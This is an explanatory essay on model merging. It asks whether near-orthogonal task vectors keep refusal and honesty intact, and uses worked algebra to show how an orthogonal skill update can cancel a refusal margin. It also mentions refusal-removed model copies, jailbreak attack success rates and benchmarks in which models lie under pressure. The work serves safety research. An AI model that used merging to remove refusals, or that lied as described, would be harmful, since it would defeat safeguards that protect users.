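# Does the orthogonality of task vectors protect alignment behaviors during model merging?

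## Task vectors, merging and the argument for safety

Model merging combines the weights of several trained neural networks into one, with no further training. The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a typical language model, that determine what the network computes, and the simplest merges just add and multiply them. The merged model takes no more compute to run than any one of its source models. According to *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026), public model hubs, where people share weights, host tens of thousands of merged models.

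A typical merge starts with a chat model trained to refuse dangerous requests. To make it better at mathematics, someone takes a second model fine-tuned on mathematics (trained further on a narrower set of examples) and adds that model's weight changes to the first. The worry is that this weakens the refusals. A common reassurance is that the weight changes for different skills tend to be almost perpendicular, so adding one should leave the effects of the others intact. The strength of this argument depends on exactly which weight changes are added to which model.

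### What a merge adds

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the central object. Take the weights of a fine-tuned model and subtract, entry by entry, the weights of the model from which the fine-tuning started. The difference is the task vector, which most papers write as τ. It is as long as the list of weights itself, and it records how far and in which direction training moved each one. Adding a task vector in full to its own starting model reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly. More interesting things happen when one adds it at a fraction of its size, or together with other task vectors:

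merged weights = base weights + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

Each λ is a merge coefficient, which scales a task vector before it is added. Ilharco and colleagues chose theirs by testing on held-out data. With image classifiers for eight tasks, adding two task vectors kept on average 98.9 percent of the accuracy of the separate fine-tuned models, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2 percent. A task vector can also encode a behavior, and subtracting the vector can reduce that behavior. When they fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, the share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8 to 0.8 percent.

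A donor is a fine-tuned model whose task vector is merged into another model. A capability vector is a task vector from training on a skill such as mathematics or code, with no safety aim, and the aligned base is the safety-trained model that receives it. The donor and base need the same architecture and, in practice, a common ancestor. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that models starting from one pretrained checkpoint usually stay in the same low-error region of weight space, so the points between them also work.

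The common methods differ in what they do to the changes before combining them.

- Task arithmetic adds the task vectors as they are, each times its coefficient.
- TIES keeps only the largest changes in each task vector (the top 20 percent in the standard recipe), picks for every weight the sign with the greater total magnitude, and averages the changes that agree with that sign, as Yadav, Tam and colleagues proposed in *TIES-Merging* (2023).
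- DARE drops changes at random with probability p and multiplies the survivors by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the expected output of each layer the same. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, could drop 90 percent of the changes with little loss.
- SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) works on two whole models instead of on task vectors. It moves from one to the other along an arc, where plain averaging takes the straight line and shortens the result. Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024), in *Arcee's MergeKit*, which describes a widely used merging toolkit, class it as an extension of weight averaging.

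### The geometry on squared paper

The task vector of an eight-billion-parameter model is an arrow in a space of eight billion dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same as for arrows on squared paper. An arrow that runs three squares right and four up is written (3, 4), and one that runs four right and three down is written (4, −3). Their inner product is the sum of the products of their matching entries, 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. Dividing the inner product by the lengths of both arrows gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at a right angle and −1 for opposite ones. These two arrows are therefore at a right angle, or orthogonal. The cosine between (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96. Making either arrow a hundred times longer would not change the cosine.

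The inner product of two weight matrices is computed the same way, by multiplying entries in matching positions and adding the products. This is the Frobenius inner product in the notation of Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026).

It does matter which arrows one compares. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned the small model Gemma-3-1B-IT twice, on two different tasks. Layer by layer, the fine-tuned weights had a cosine above 0.99987 with the weights of the base, because fine-tuning moves weights only slightly. The two task vectors had a cosine of 0.011. Two models can thus be almost parallel while the changes that made them are almost perpendicular. (SLERP, which compares whole models, gave them nearly the same merge as plain averaging for this reason.)

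Projection splits a vector into two parts, one along a chosen axis and one perpendicular to it. For the vector (3, 4) and the horizontal axis, these parts are (3, 0) and (0, 4). The vector's squared length is 9 + 16 = 25, of which 9, or 36 percent, lies along the axis. In more dimensions, a plane or something larger can replace the axis. Each of these is a subspace, the set of all vectors that can be built from a few chosen directions. The share of a vector's squared length that lies inside a subspace is its energy fraction. Projection methods for merging remove the part of the added vector that lies in a protected subspace and keep the rest.

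The chosen directions usually come from a singular value decomposition, or SVD. A weight matrix turns each input arrow into an output arrow. If the inputs to a two-by-two matrix are all the arrows of length one, the tips of the outputs trace an ellipse. For each axis of that ellipse, the SVD gives the half-length (the singular value), the direction (the left singular vector) and the input direction that lands on it (the right singular vector). If the ellipse is long and thin, its long axis alone describes the matrix almost completely, so the matrix is approximately low-rank. Crisostomi argues that task vectors are approximately low-rank because they behave roughly like gradients, the directions along which training adjusts the weights, and gradients are approximately low-rank. Researchers therefore often keep only the leading few singular directions of a task vector, but they have to choose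 how many. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, found that the number they needed to retain 95 percent of the energy varied from layer to layer.

Some donor models have low-rank task vectors because of how they were trained. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes a weight matrix W and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. That product, apart from a fixed scaling factor, is the layer's task vector. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method cut the number of trainable values by a factor of about 10,000.

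### Refusal, harm recognition and honesty

Of the many behaviors that safety training covers, three matter most in measurements of merged models. Their scores differ more than one might expect of behaviors that are all called "safety."

The usual measure of refusal is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. Ma and colleagues use 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and count a success only if two separate classifier models both label the answer unsafe. This rule matched the researchers' own labels on 84 of 100 answers. Static ASR uses fixed prompts that present each request as written. For adaptive ASR, an attacker has a fixed computing budget to search for a prompt that works against the specific model. The two scores can differ greatly even before any merging. On the same 50 requests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a static ASR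 of 0.24 and an adaptive ASR of 0.48, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 0.20 and 0.22. Ma and colleagues connect the gap with earlier findings that refusal depends heavily on the first few words of an answer, which is also the part that a fixed prompt tests.

A model can score an ASR of zero by refusing every prompt, including harmless ones. Choudhary and colleagues therefore report both the refusal rate on jailbreak prompts (harmful requests in some disguise) and benign compliance, the share of harmless prompts that the model does not refuse. The refusal rate and the ASR may not add up to 100%, because a garbled answer to a harmful request is neither a refusal nor a successful attack.

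Harm recognition is the ability to tell how harmful a request is, regardless of how the model responds to it. Choudhary and colleagues measure it as classification accuracy on CARES, a set of medical prompts with four grades of harmfulness. Their two fine-tuned models were each good at either recognition or refusal, but not both. The model trained on CARES graded 77.0 percent of prompts correctly but refused only 0.8 percent of jailbreaks. The model trained to refuse turned down 88.0 percent of jailbreaks but graded only 0.8 percent of prompts correctly. Guessing among four equally common grades would get 25 percent right, so the refusal model's accuracy presumably also depends on whether it produces a grade at all.

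Honesty is the hardest of the three to measure. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made with the intent that the listener take it as true. They first put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to misstate a fact. They then ask about the same fact several times without that pressure to find the model's belief, and compare that belief with the earlier statement. The honesty score is one minus the share of lies. Evasive answers do not count as lies, so a merge that made a model more evasive could raise its score. Ren and colleagues measure accuracy, which is whether the belief is true, separately from honesty. The separation matters because, across 27 models, more training compute correlated with higher accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty (−0.60).

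Yang and colleagues, by contrast, treat honesty as avoiding hallucination and misinformation, and they measure it with a hallucination test. Ren and colleagues don't count a sincere mistake as a lie, so a donor that only supplied more facts could improve the hallucination score without making the model more honest by their definition. Results for "honesty" under the two scores are therefore not interchangeable.

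### Where safety sits in the sum

Experiments on merging and safety come in two forms that are easy to confuse.

In one form of merging, the base model is already aligned. Ma and colleagues, for example, take an aligned base such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and add a mathematics LoRA at coefficients from 0.2 to 1.0. The sum includes a capability vector but no separate safety vector, so if the merged model refuses less than the base did, the added vector has damaged the base's existing safety behavior.

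In the other form, safety is itself a task vector, added to others. For example, Choudhary and colleagues use two fine-tuned Gemma models, one for grading harm and one for refusing. Yang and colleagues merge models that they trained separately for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. *Orthogonal Model Merging* (2026) uses a more typical mix, combining a safety expert with experts in instruction following, mathematics, coding and multilingual text, all fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B.

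A poor result means different things in the two cases. *Orthogonal Yet Coupled* (2026) reports safety scores for merges on Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over four tests, with higher scores being better. The starting model scores 32.58, the individual experts 83.38, and a task-arithmetic merge 41.12. The starting model had little safety to lose, so the low merged score shows that the merge lost most of the safety expert's gain. Some loss of this kind can occur without any conflict between task vectors, because a plain average of two models halves each task vector.

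The cosine between two task vectors bears directly on safety only when one of the vectors added in the merge is a safety vector. If safety is already in the base model, a near-zero cosine between a mathematics vector and a code vector implies nothing about refusal. Comparing a capability vector with safety then requires constructing a representation of safety. Ma and colleagues subtract the weights of a public copy modified to remove refusals from those of the aligned base, and use the leading singular directions of the difference in each layer as a safety subspace.

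### The argument in four steps

With these pieces in place, the case for safe merging runs as follows.

1. Task vectors for different skills are near-orthogonal, meaning that their cosine is close to zero.
2. Orthogonal weight changes do not interfere with each other's effects.
3. Safety behavior occupies its own directions in weight space, apart from those that skills use.
4. Therefore, merging a capability vector into an aligned base leaves its safety behavior intact.

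Ilharco and colleagues observed near-orthogonality among the task vectors of their image classifiers and speculated that it lets task vectors add with little interference. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that they never tested near-orthogonality as a condition for clean addition. Later work states the link more firmly. Song and Zheng write that addition relies critically on task vectors occupying approximately orthogonal subspaces. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Xiong and colleagues (2024) with deriving that orthogonality is sufficient to eliminate the "merging gap", which is how far a merged model falls short of its source models.

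*RAIN-Merging* (2026) treats the orthogonality between a reasoning model's task vector and an instruction-following model's as a sign of minimal interference between the two capabilities. But it adds a separate constraint to protect the format in which the reasoning model sets out its thinking, on the ground that orthogonal weights do not guarantee that this format survives.

The claim that safety has its own directions draws on different research. Ma and colleagues cite Wei and colleagues (2024), who found that the weights responsible for safety are sparse and largely separate from those that matter for usefulness. They also cite Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found that roughly one direction in a model's internal activations mediates refusal. On that basis, Ma and colleagues describe genuine skills as orthogonal to the safety subspace, and vectors that remove refusal as lying within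 it. Without this step, the argument would not apply to an aligned base model, because near-orthogonality between skills is a relation among task vectors, and the base model's safety is not in the form of a task vector.

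## How orthogonality is measured and what chance predicts

The claim that task vectors for different skills are nearly orthogonal goes back to a short discussion in the paper in which Ilharco and colleagues introduced task vectors. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, separately on several image collections and computed the cosine between the task vectors. Most pairs were close to orthogonal. The largest cosines were between task vectors for collections that call for similar skills. MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs) all require a model to read digits, and EuroSAT and RESISC45 both consist of satellite images.

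Ilharco and colleagues only speculated that the small cosines keep interference low. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) points out that their experiments cover only almost orthogonal tasks, which leaves other cases little explored. However, some of the same researchers had found earlier that the MNIST task vector by itself can improve accuracy on SVHN, so a larger cosine can indicate that one task helps another as well as that they conflict.

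Later papers often dropped the caution. Dmonte, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Training Efficiency and Reducing Maintenance Costs via Language Specific Model Merging*, write that Ilharco and colleagues showed the link between low interference and good merges. *DivMerge* (2025) treats near-zero cosines as well known and takes them to mean that the tasks are disentangled enough to merge. But *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) describes the cosines between ordinary CLIP task vectors as significant correlation and proposes a training change to reduce it. Whether a cosine of 0.08, for example, counts as close to zero depends on what it is compared with.

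### The cosine between two task vectors

The global cosine is the inner product of two whole task vectors, divided by both their lengths:

cos(τ₁, τ₂) = ⟨τ₁, τ₂⟩ / (‖τ₁‖ ‖τ₂‖)

If τ₁ and τ₂ point in random directions in a space of d dimensions, their cosine averages zero, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from zero) of 1/√d. The cosine does not depend on the choice of axes or the lengths of the vectors, so we can place the first axis along τ₁ and scale τ₂ to length one. The cosine is then the first entry of τ₂, which averages zero because it is equally likely to be positive or negative. The squares of the d entries add up to one, and the entries all follow the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d, which gives a standard deviation of 1/√d.

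In three dimensions, every cosine from −1 to 1 between two random directions is equally likely, as *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) illustrates, while in 500 dimensions nearly all of them are close to zero. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) derives the same 1/√d scale under looser conditions, which require the entries to be independent, average zero and not produce extreme values too often. With a billion dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.00003, so two lists of a billion random numbers are nearly perpendicular even without any separation of skills.

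The two Gemma vectors of Choudhary and colleagues, one for grading harm and one for refusing, had a cosine of 0.011. They are nearly perpendicular, at an angle of 89.4 degrees, and only about 0.01 percent of the squared length of either vector lies along the other. But the model has about a billion weights, so the cosine is about 350 times the standard deviation of the cosine between random vectors, and the two vectors are almost certainly related.

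Such multiples of chance are easy to misread, though, because the chance value shrinks as models grow, so even a trivial resemblance produces an enormous ratio in a large model. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* therefore avoids these ratios and compares its cosines with a measured floor and ceiling. The floor comes from pairs of random LoRA adapters with the same shapes and rank as the trained ones. Their cosines were below 0.0001, whether or not they were given the trained adapters' singular values. The ceiling comes from two checkpoints of one training run, whose task vectors had a cosine of 0.78 to 0.81. Task vectors from models trained by reinforcement learning for different tasks had cosines of 0.06 to 0.10. These are thousands of standard deviations above zero (the standard deviation among the random adapters was about 0.00002), but only about an eighth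 of the ceiling. The cosines also grew during training, whereas an artifact of the adapters' construction would have stayed at the floor.

A random vector is also a poor baseline for an unrelated skill. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* compares the first training step on several datasets with the direction in weight space that makes broadly harmful answers more likely. The cosine was 0.019 for insecure code, 0.023 for harmless chat, 0.032 for a version of the insecure code in which the answers no longer matched the prompts, and 0.000003 for a random direction. These are single training steps, not finished task vectors, but they suggest that training on almost any two datasets of real text moves a model's weights in slightly similar directions. A cosine of 0.01 or 0.02 between task vectors may therefore mean little more than that both models learned from text.

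### Overlap between leading directions

A weight matrix responds to some directions of its input and writes to some directions of its output. The cosine combines both in one number, so it can be zero even when two changes respond to the same input. For example, suppose one change to a two-by-two matrix has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and another has a 1 in the bottom left corner and zeros elsewhere. No nonzero entries share a position, so the cosine is zero. Yet both changes respond only to the first input, which one sends to the first output and the other to the second.

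Subspace overlap separates input from output. For each weight change in a layer, take the r leading right singular vectors, which are the input directions to which the change responds most strongly, and make them the columns of a matrix V. If the layer's input has n entries, V has n rows and r columns. The overlap between two changes is

overlap = ‖V₁ᵀV₂‖² / r

The entries of V₁ᵀV₂ are the cosines between each direction in one set and each direction in the other. The sum of their squares, divided by r, is 1 if the two subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. With r = 1, the two-by-two example has an overlap of 1, although its cosine is 0. The same calculation with the left singular vectors, which describe the output, gives an overlap of 0. Subspace overlap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it was computed from the left or right singular vectors.

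A random vector in n dimensions has on average 1/n of its squared length along each of n perpendicular axes, so an r-dimensional subspace contains on average r/n of it. The average overlap expected by chance between two r-dimensional subspaces is therefore r/n. For 16 directions in 768 dimensions, that is 16/768, or about 0.021.

Xia (2026), in *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging*, measured this overlap for eight versions of a CLIP model, fine-tuned on the same eight tasks that Ilharco and colleagues had merged. The comparison covers 53 weight matrices, some of them wider than 768, which lowers the average chance value to 0.018. The mean overlap was 0.179, about ten times the chance value. Even the least similar pairs, such as handwritten digits and photographs of scenes, reached 0.130. Overlap was highest for MNIST and SVHN (0.338), GTSRB and SVHN (0.278), and EuroSAT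 and RESISC45 (0.272). Ilharco and colleagues had noticed the same groupings in their cosines.

Xia found a similar result for language models, using eight copies of RoBERTa-large, an older text model, each fine-tuned on a different language-understanding task. Their mean overlap was 0.142, against a chance value of 0.0157. The measure averages squared cosines, so the typical cosine is larger than the overlap figure. For example, an overlap of 0.179 corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.42 between matched directions, compared with about 0.13 by chance.

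Xia compared the task vectors of the same eight CLIP models matrix by matrix and found a mean cosine of only 0.083. Across the 28 pairs, the cosine and the overlap had a correlation of 0.84, so the cosine gives a fair idea of which tasks resemble each other most. But pairs with the same cosine can have different overlaps. Textures and handwritten digits had a cosine of 0.074 and an overlap of 0.134, while car models and scenes had the same cosine but an overlap of 0.209.

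Small cosines also add up when a merge has many donors. If eight task vectors of equal length were exactly perpendicular, the squared length of their sum would be 8 times the squared length of one vector. With a cosine of 0.083 between every pair, it would be about 12.6 times, which is 58 percent more than in the perpendicular case.

### Energy inside a chosen subspace

Subspace overlap counts each of the r leading directions equally, however strong or weak the change is along it, and it ignores everything outside them. The energy fraction measures how much of the change itself lies in a chosen subspace:

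energy fraction = ‖ΔP‖² / ‖Δ‖²

Δ is the change to one weight matrix, and multiplying by P keeps only the part of it that responds to inputs in the subspace. If the energy of Δ spreads evenly over m dimensions, a k-dimensional subspace contains k/m of that energy.

Xia calculated how much of each task's weight change lies in the directions that the other seven tasks use most. With 16 directions per task, the seven tasks span at most 112 directions, so the share expected by chance in a matrix of width 768 is at most 112/768, or 14.6 percent. The measured average was about 37 percent. Xia also tested the chance value directly in one matrix from the first attention layer. A random 112-dimensional subspace contained 14 percent of the energy of the MNIST change, as the formula predicts, while the directions of the other seven tasks contained 62 percent.

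An overlap figure is comparable only to a chance value computed in the same units and for the same subspace size. Xia mostly reports shares of length, which are the square roots of shares of energy. Converted to shares of length, the 37 percent becomes 61 percent and the chance value rises from 14.6 to 38 percent. With 64 directions per task instead of 16, the other seven tasks cover about 72 percent of a change's energy, but a random subspace of that size would cover up to 58 percent in a matrix of width 768.

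Unlike the cosine, the energy fraction also depends on which vector is projected. About 9 percent of the MNIST change's energy lies in the scene classifier's 16 leading directions, but only about 6 percent of the scene classifier's energy lies in MNIST's leading directions. The share of a capability vector's energy inside a safety subspace is therefore a different quantity from the share of a safety vector's energy inside the capability's leading directions.

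For Xia's eight CLIP models, the three measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Chance value | Measured average |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, matrix by matrix | 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d (0.0013 for a 768-by-768 matrix) | 0.083 |
| Subspace overlap, r = 16 | r/n (0.018 over all matrices) | 0.179 |
| Energy fraction in the other tasks' directions | k/m (14.6 percent at width 768) | about 37 percent |

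Xia describes these task vectors as nearly orthogonal in one passage and says in another that no pair is anywhere near orthogonal. Both descriptions are correct, because the first refers to the cosine and the second to the overlap.

### Reasoning, instructions and languages

The best published evidence that task vectors point in separate directions comes from larger language models. *RAIN-Merging* compares the task vector of a reasoning model with that of an instruction-following model at three sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The similarity between their leading subspaces was below 0.1 in nearly every layer and module.

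This figure and Xia's are on different scales. Both use 16 directions, but this one takes left singular vectors, so it describes outputs. The calculation pairs the directions in the two subspaces as closely as possible and averages the 16 cosines without squaring them, so the chance value is a little below √(r/n) instead of r/n. For a matrix with 5,120 outputs, the main width of the 14-billion model, it is about 0.05, so a similarity of 0.1 would be about twice what chance predicts. Narrower matrices have higher chance values. With 1,536 outputs, the chance value is about 0.09, so a result below 0.1 could hardly be distinguished from chance.

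Squaring 0.1 gives roughly 0.01, far below the vision models' 0.179. The reasoning and instruction vectors therefore seem to write to largely separate directions, which is a stronger finding than a low global cosine. They could still respond to the same inputs, as the two-by-two matrices above do despite writing to perpendicular outputs.

Dmonte and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on summarization, commonsense reasoning and sentiment classification, with a separate adapter for each of five languages. The cosines between vectors for the same task in different languages were comparatively low, even between English and German, although the researchers had expected these vectors to be similar. The cosines were lower for reasoning and sentiment than for summarization. The researchers suggest that each language needs its own adjustments, partly because the base model was trained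 on much more English than any other language.

This weakens the case for reading a low cosine as a sign of separate skills, since these models had all learned the same task. Despite the low cosines, when Dmonte and colleagues merged the models by simple addition (task arithmetic), the results gave inconsistent and irrelevant outputs, so they turned to TIES and other methods. The merge coefficients, rather than the angles, may have caused the failure.

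### What a low cosine leaves open

The evidence supports near-orthogonality in a narrow sense. The global cosine between task vectors for different skills is usually about 0.1 or less, so little of either vector lies along the other. The evidence does not show that task vectors are as unrelated as random ones. In the models where Xia measured input directions, it also contradicts the idea that different skills occupy separate subspaces. The reasoning and instruction vectors come closer to occupying separate subspaces, but only on the output side.

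Almost any two vectors in a space this large should have a low cosine, so a low cosine is weak evidence of anything further, and only a high one would be surprising. A more informative test would compare the overlap between two skills with the overlap between other pairs of training runs on the same base model, some on related tasks and some on unrelated ones. It would report the overlap on both the input and the output side.

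The cosine also leaves out the vectors' lengths. Suppose a capability vector is ten times as long as a safety vector and the cosine between them is −0.1, which most people would call near-orthogonal. The capability vector's component along the safety direction is then as long as the whole safety vector and points the opposite way, so at equal merge coefficients the two vectors cancel exactly along that direction.

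Even a perpendicular change can do damage if it is large enough. As a control, Ilharco and colleagues replaced task vectors with random vectors of the same length in every layer, which are almost exactly perpendicular to every task vector. The random vectors had little effect at modest coefficients, but as the coefficient increased, accuracy fell on both the target task and the control task, ImageNet, a general image-classification test.

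## What orthogonal weight changes guarantee, and what they do not

Even if two task vectors were exactly orthogonal, with a cosine of 0 instead of 0.01, this would imply much less about the model's outputs than the argument for safe merging needs. A few lines of algebra show this for a single linear layer, and adding more layers makes the problem worse.

### One linear layer

A linear layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. With two weight changes, Δ₁ and Δ₂, the output becomes

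(W + Δ₁ + Δ₂)x = Wx + Δ₁x + Δ₂x

In a single linear layer, the effects of Δ₁ and Δ₂ on the output add, whatever the angle between them. Functional interference is the difference between a merged model's outputs and the outputs expected if the separate effects added, so in such a layer it is always zero. But zero interference does not protect alignment behaviors, because Δ₂x may still be large enough to change what the model does.

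Δ₂ leaves the output on x unchanged only if Δ₂x = 0. Each entry of Δ₂x is the inner product of x with one row of Δ₂, so every row must be perpendicular to x. With many protected inputs, every row must be perpendicular to all of them. The vectors that meet this condition form the null space of the protected inputs. *KUDA* (2026), which presents a method for making language models forget selected knowledge, includes a short proof that an update in this null space leaves the layer's output unchanged.

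This condition is far stricter than orthogonality. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, Δ₂ has about 16.8 million entries. A zero inner product with Δ₁ imposes only one equation on those entries, while leaving the output unchanged on a single protected input imposes 4,096, one for each output.

The simplest weight changes respond to one input direction v and write to one output direction u. For two such changes, the inner product of the matrices is

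⟨Δ₁, Δ₂⟩ = (u₁ · u₂)(v₁ · v₂)

*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* uses the general form of this identity to compare LoRA adapters with little computation. The product is zero if either factor is zero, so two orthogonal changes can still respond to the same input.

Orthogonality between two weight changes, Δ₁ and Δ₂, guarantees that the inner product of the output changes, Δ₁x and Δ₂x, averages zero if the inputs x are spread evenly in all directions. Harmful prompts presumably do not produce such evenly spread inputs, since a model could hardly recognize these prompts if their inputs had nothing in common. Even if the two output changes are perpendicular on every input, both can still be large.

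### An orthogonal update that removes refusal

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and a harmful prompt produces the hidden input (1, 0). The safety update S has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), so it sends this input to (1, 0). The skill update C has the rows (0, 0) and (c, 0), where c is positive, so it sends the same input to (0, c). S and C have no nonzero entries in the same position, so their inner product is 0 for every value of c.

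Now suppose the refusal score is the first output minus the second, and the model refuses when the score is positive. This is realistic because a language model picks its next word by comparing scores, such as those for "Sorry" and "Sure". For simplicity, assume the original weights contribute nothing on this input. With the safety update alone, the score is 1. With both updates, the output is (1, c) and the score is 1 − c. The model still refuses at c = 0.5, with half the margin, but complies at c = 2, where the score is −1.

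The safety update still contributes as much as it did before the merge, but the skill update adds more to the other side of the comparison. A smaller merge coefficient λ on the skill update helps, because the score is 1 − λc. At c = 2, the model still refuses if λ is below 0.5. The cosine is 0 throughout, so it can't be used to find this limit. The calculation is the same for an aligned base, where S is part of the original weights instead of a separate task vector.

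Neither way of projecting the skill update preserves both the refusal and the skill. The first removes the skill update's output along (1, 0), the output direction of the safety update. The skill update has no output in that direction, so it is unchanged and the score stays at 1 − c. The second removes the skill update's response to the input (1, 0). This sets the first column of C to zero and brings the score back to 1, but it also removes the skill, because C has nonzero entries only in that column.

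Removing the skill update's component along the output direction (1, −1), which the refusal score is computed from, would work. It turns (0, c) into (c/2, c/2), which adds equally to both sides of the comparison. But finding this direction requires knowing how the later layers turn these outputs into a refusal, and the safety update does not contain that information.

Projection on the input side removes only part of the skill if the skill also uses an input of its own. Suppose C has the rows (0, 0) and (c, d), so it also responds to the second input. Projection then removes c and keeps d. The output for a math prompt with the hidden input (0, 1) is unchanged, but the output for one with the hidden input (1, 1) changes from c + d to d. How much math skill is lost depends on how far ordinary math prompts share input directions with harmful ones.

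Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, works out this trade-off for a model that learns one task after another. He keeps the earlier layers fixed and trains only a final linear layer with a single output, so the weight change Δ is a vector. The loss that this change adds on the old task is

added loss = ½ ΔᵀΣΔ

where Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the old task's inputs. It is zero only if Δ avoids every direction that those inputs use. In simulations with 160 random pairs of tasks, the formula matched the measured loss to machine precision.

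Störk then simulated two tasks that shared input directions but needed different outputs for them. Ordinary training on the new task raised the old task's loss by 13.94. Projection kept the old task intact but left an error of 13.94 on the new one. In a simulation with full overlap, the best possible merge compromised between the tasks, with a combined loss of 1.0 instead of the 2.0 that came from fully preserving either task. If the old task is refusal, such a compromise loses some of the refusal behavior.

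Störk describes ordinary orthogonality between task vectors as the special case in which the inputs are spread evenly in all directions. Even then, orthogonality does not prevent added loss, because Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the added loss is proportional to the squared length of Δ, whatever its angle to the old task's vector.

Some researchers therefore replace the ordinary inner product with one that accounts for the inputs. When Störk merged models for five rotations of handwritten digits, the leftover error was 0.032 with an inner product based on Σ and 0.38 with the ordinary one. *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap* (2026) compares weight changes by their effects on a model's activations and concludes that the key to reducing interference is "not merely to orthogonalize task vectors".

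### Many layers

The null-space condition carries over to deep networks. If the change to the first layer maps every protected input to zero, that layer's output on those inputs stays the same. The second layer then receives the same values as before, so if its own change maps those values to zero, its output also stays the same, and likewise for each later layer. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) works through this argument for a three-layer network, and *CovarNav* (2023), another work on making networks forget, states the general result. The argument still holds with nonlinear steps between the layers, since every intermediate value is unchanged.

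Exact protection soon leaves no room for other weight changes. In a transformer, it has to cover every token of a protected prompt, because attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each token supplies one input vector per layer. Once the protected prompts supply 4,096 linearly independent vectors, a layer with 4,096 inputs has no null space left. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) calls an exact null space unrealistic to expect and points out that the usual approximations reintroduce interference. *CovarNav* has a setting for how much of the inputs' energy to protect, and lowering it leaves more room for new changes but increases the risk of forgetting.

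Orthogonality has no such layer-by-layer argument behind it, and in a network with more than one layer, the effects of two updates may not even add. Consider two layers with one weight each, so that the output is w₂w₁x, and let both weights and x equal 1. A safety update adds 1 to the first weight and a skill update adds 1 to the second, so their task vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are orthogonal. Each update alone raises the output from 1 to 2. The merged model outputs 2 × 2 = 4, whereas adding the two effects would give 3. The extra 1 is the product of the two weight changes, a cross term that exists only in the merged model. Any two donors trained on different layers have exactly orthogonal task vectors, but merging them can still produce cross terms.

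Nonlinearities can also make orthogonal updates interact. A ReLU, a common building block, passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose a prompt gives it an input of −1.5, and each of two orthogonal updates adds 1 to that input. Either update alone raises the input to −0.5, which leaves the output at 0, but merging both raises the input and output to 0.5.

Normalization layers rescale a vector to a fixed length, so a change to one entry affects the others. Suppose the later layers in the refusal example use only the first output. Without normalization, the skill update would be harmless because it changes only the second. If a normalization step first scales vectors to length 1, (1, 0) stays the same but (1, 2) becomes roughly (0.45, 0.89), so the perpendicular update cuts the safety signal by more than half.

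*RAIN-Merging*, which adds an instruction-following model's task vector to a reasoning model, shows by counting dimensions why orthogonality cannot guarantee that a model's outputs stay fixed. It aims to protect the outputs at the markers around the model's reasoning. In each weight matrix, the instruction vector's 16 leading input directions and 16 leading output directions span a space of 16 × 16 = 256 dimensions, which makes 256K dimensions for K matrices. Suppose the protected outputs respond to r independent directions of weight change. If r is larger than 256K, then, barring a coincidence, every nonzero change in that space alters the protected outputs. If r is smaller, some changes leave the outputs unchanged, but most still alter them. This calculation does not depend on the angle between the instruction vector and the reasoning vector.

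### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, define the property that merging actually needs, which they call weight disentanglement. Each task has its own region of inputs, and the regions do not overlap. A model is disentangled if it meets two conditions for every choice of merge coefficients within some range:

- On an input from one task's region, the merged model gives the same output as the base with only that task's vector added.
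- On an input outside all the regions, it gives the same output as the base.

Orthogonality describes weights, while disentanglement describes outputs on particular inputs. Disentanglement also depends on the merge coefficients, which the cosine between task vectors does not measure. To compute the disentanglement error for two tasks, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues take inputs from one task's region and find the share on which the merged classifier's label differs from that of the model with only that task's vector. They do the same for the other task and add the two shares. For pairs of CLIP task vectors, this error was small near the base model and grew as the coefficients rose above 1, although the angle between the vectors did not change.

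If fine-tuning changed the weights so little that the network stayed linear in them, there would be no cross terms. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by applying the task vectors to a linear approximation of the network around the base. For the smallest CLIP model, this lowered the accuracy of an eight-task merge from 71.4 to 57.1 percent, so the real merge depends on nonlinear effects. But the linear merge kept 81.9 percent of its single-task accuracy, compared with 76.5 percent for the real merge. Fine-tuning the linear approximation from the start gave the best merge, which reached 76.5 percent accuracy and kept 85.4 percent of its single-task accuracy.

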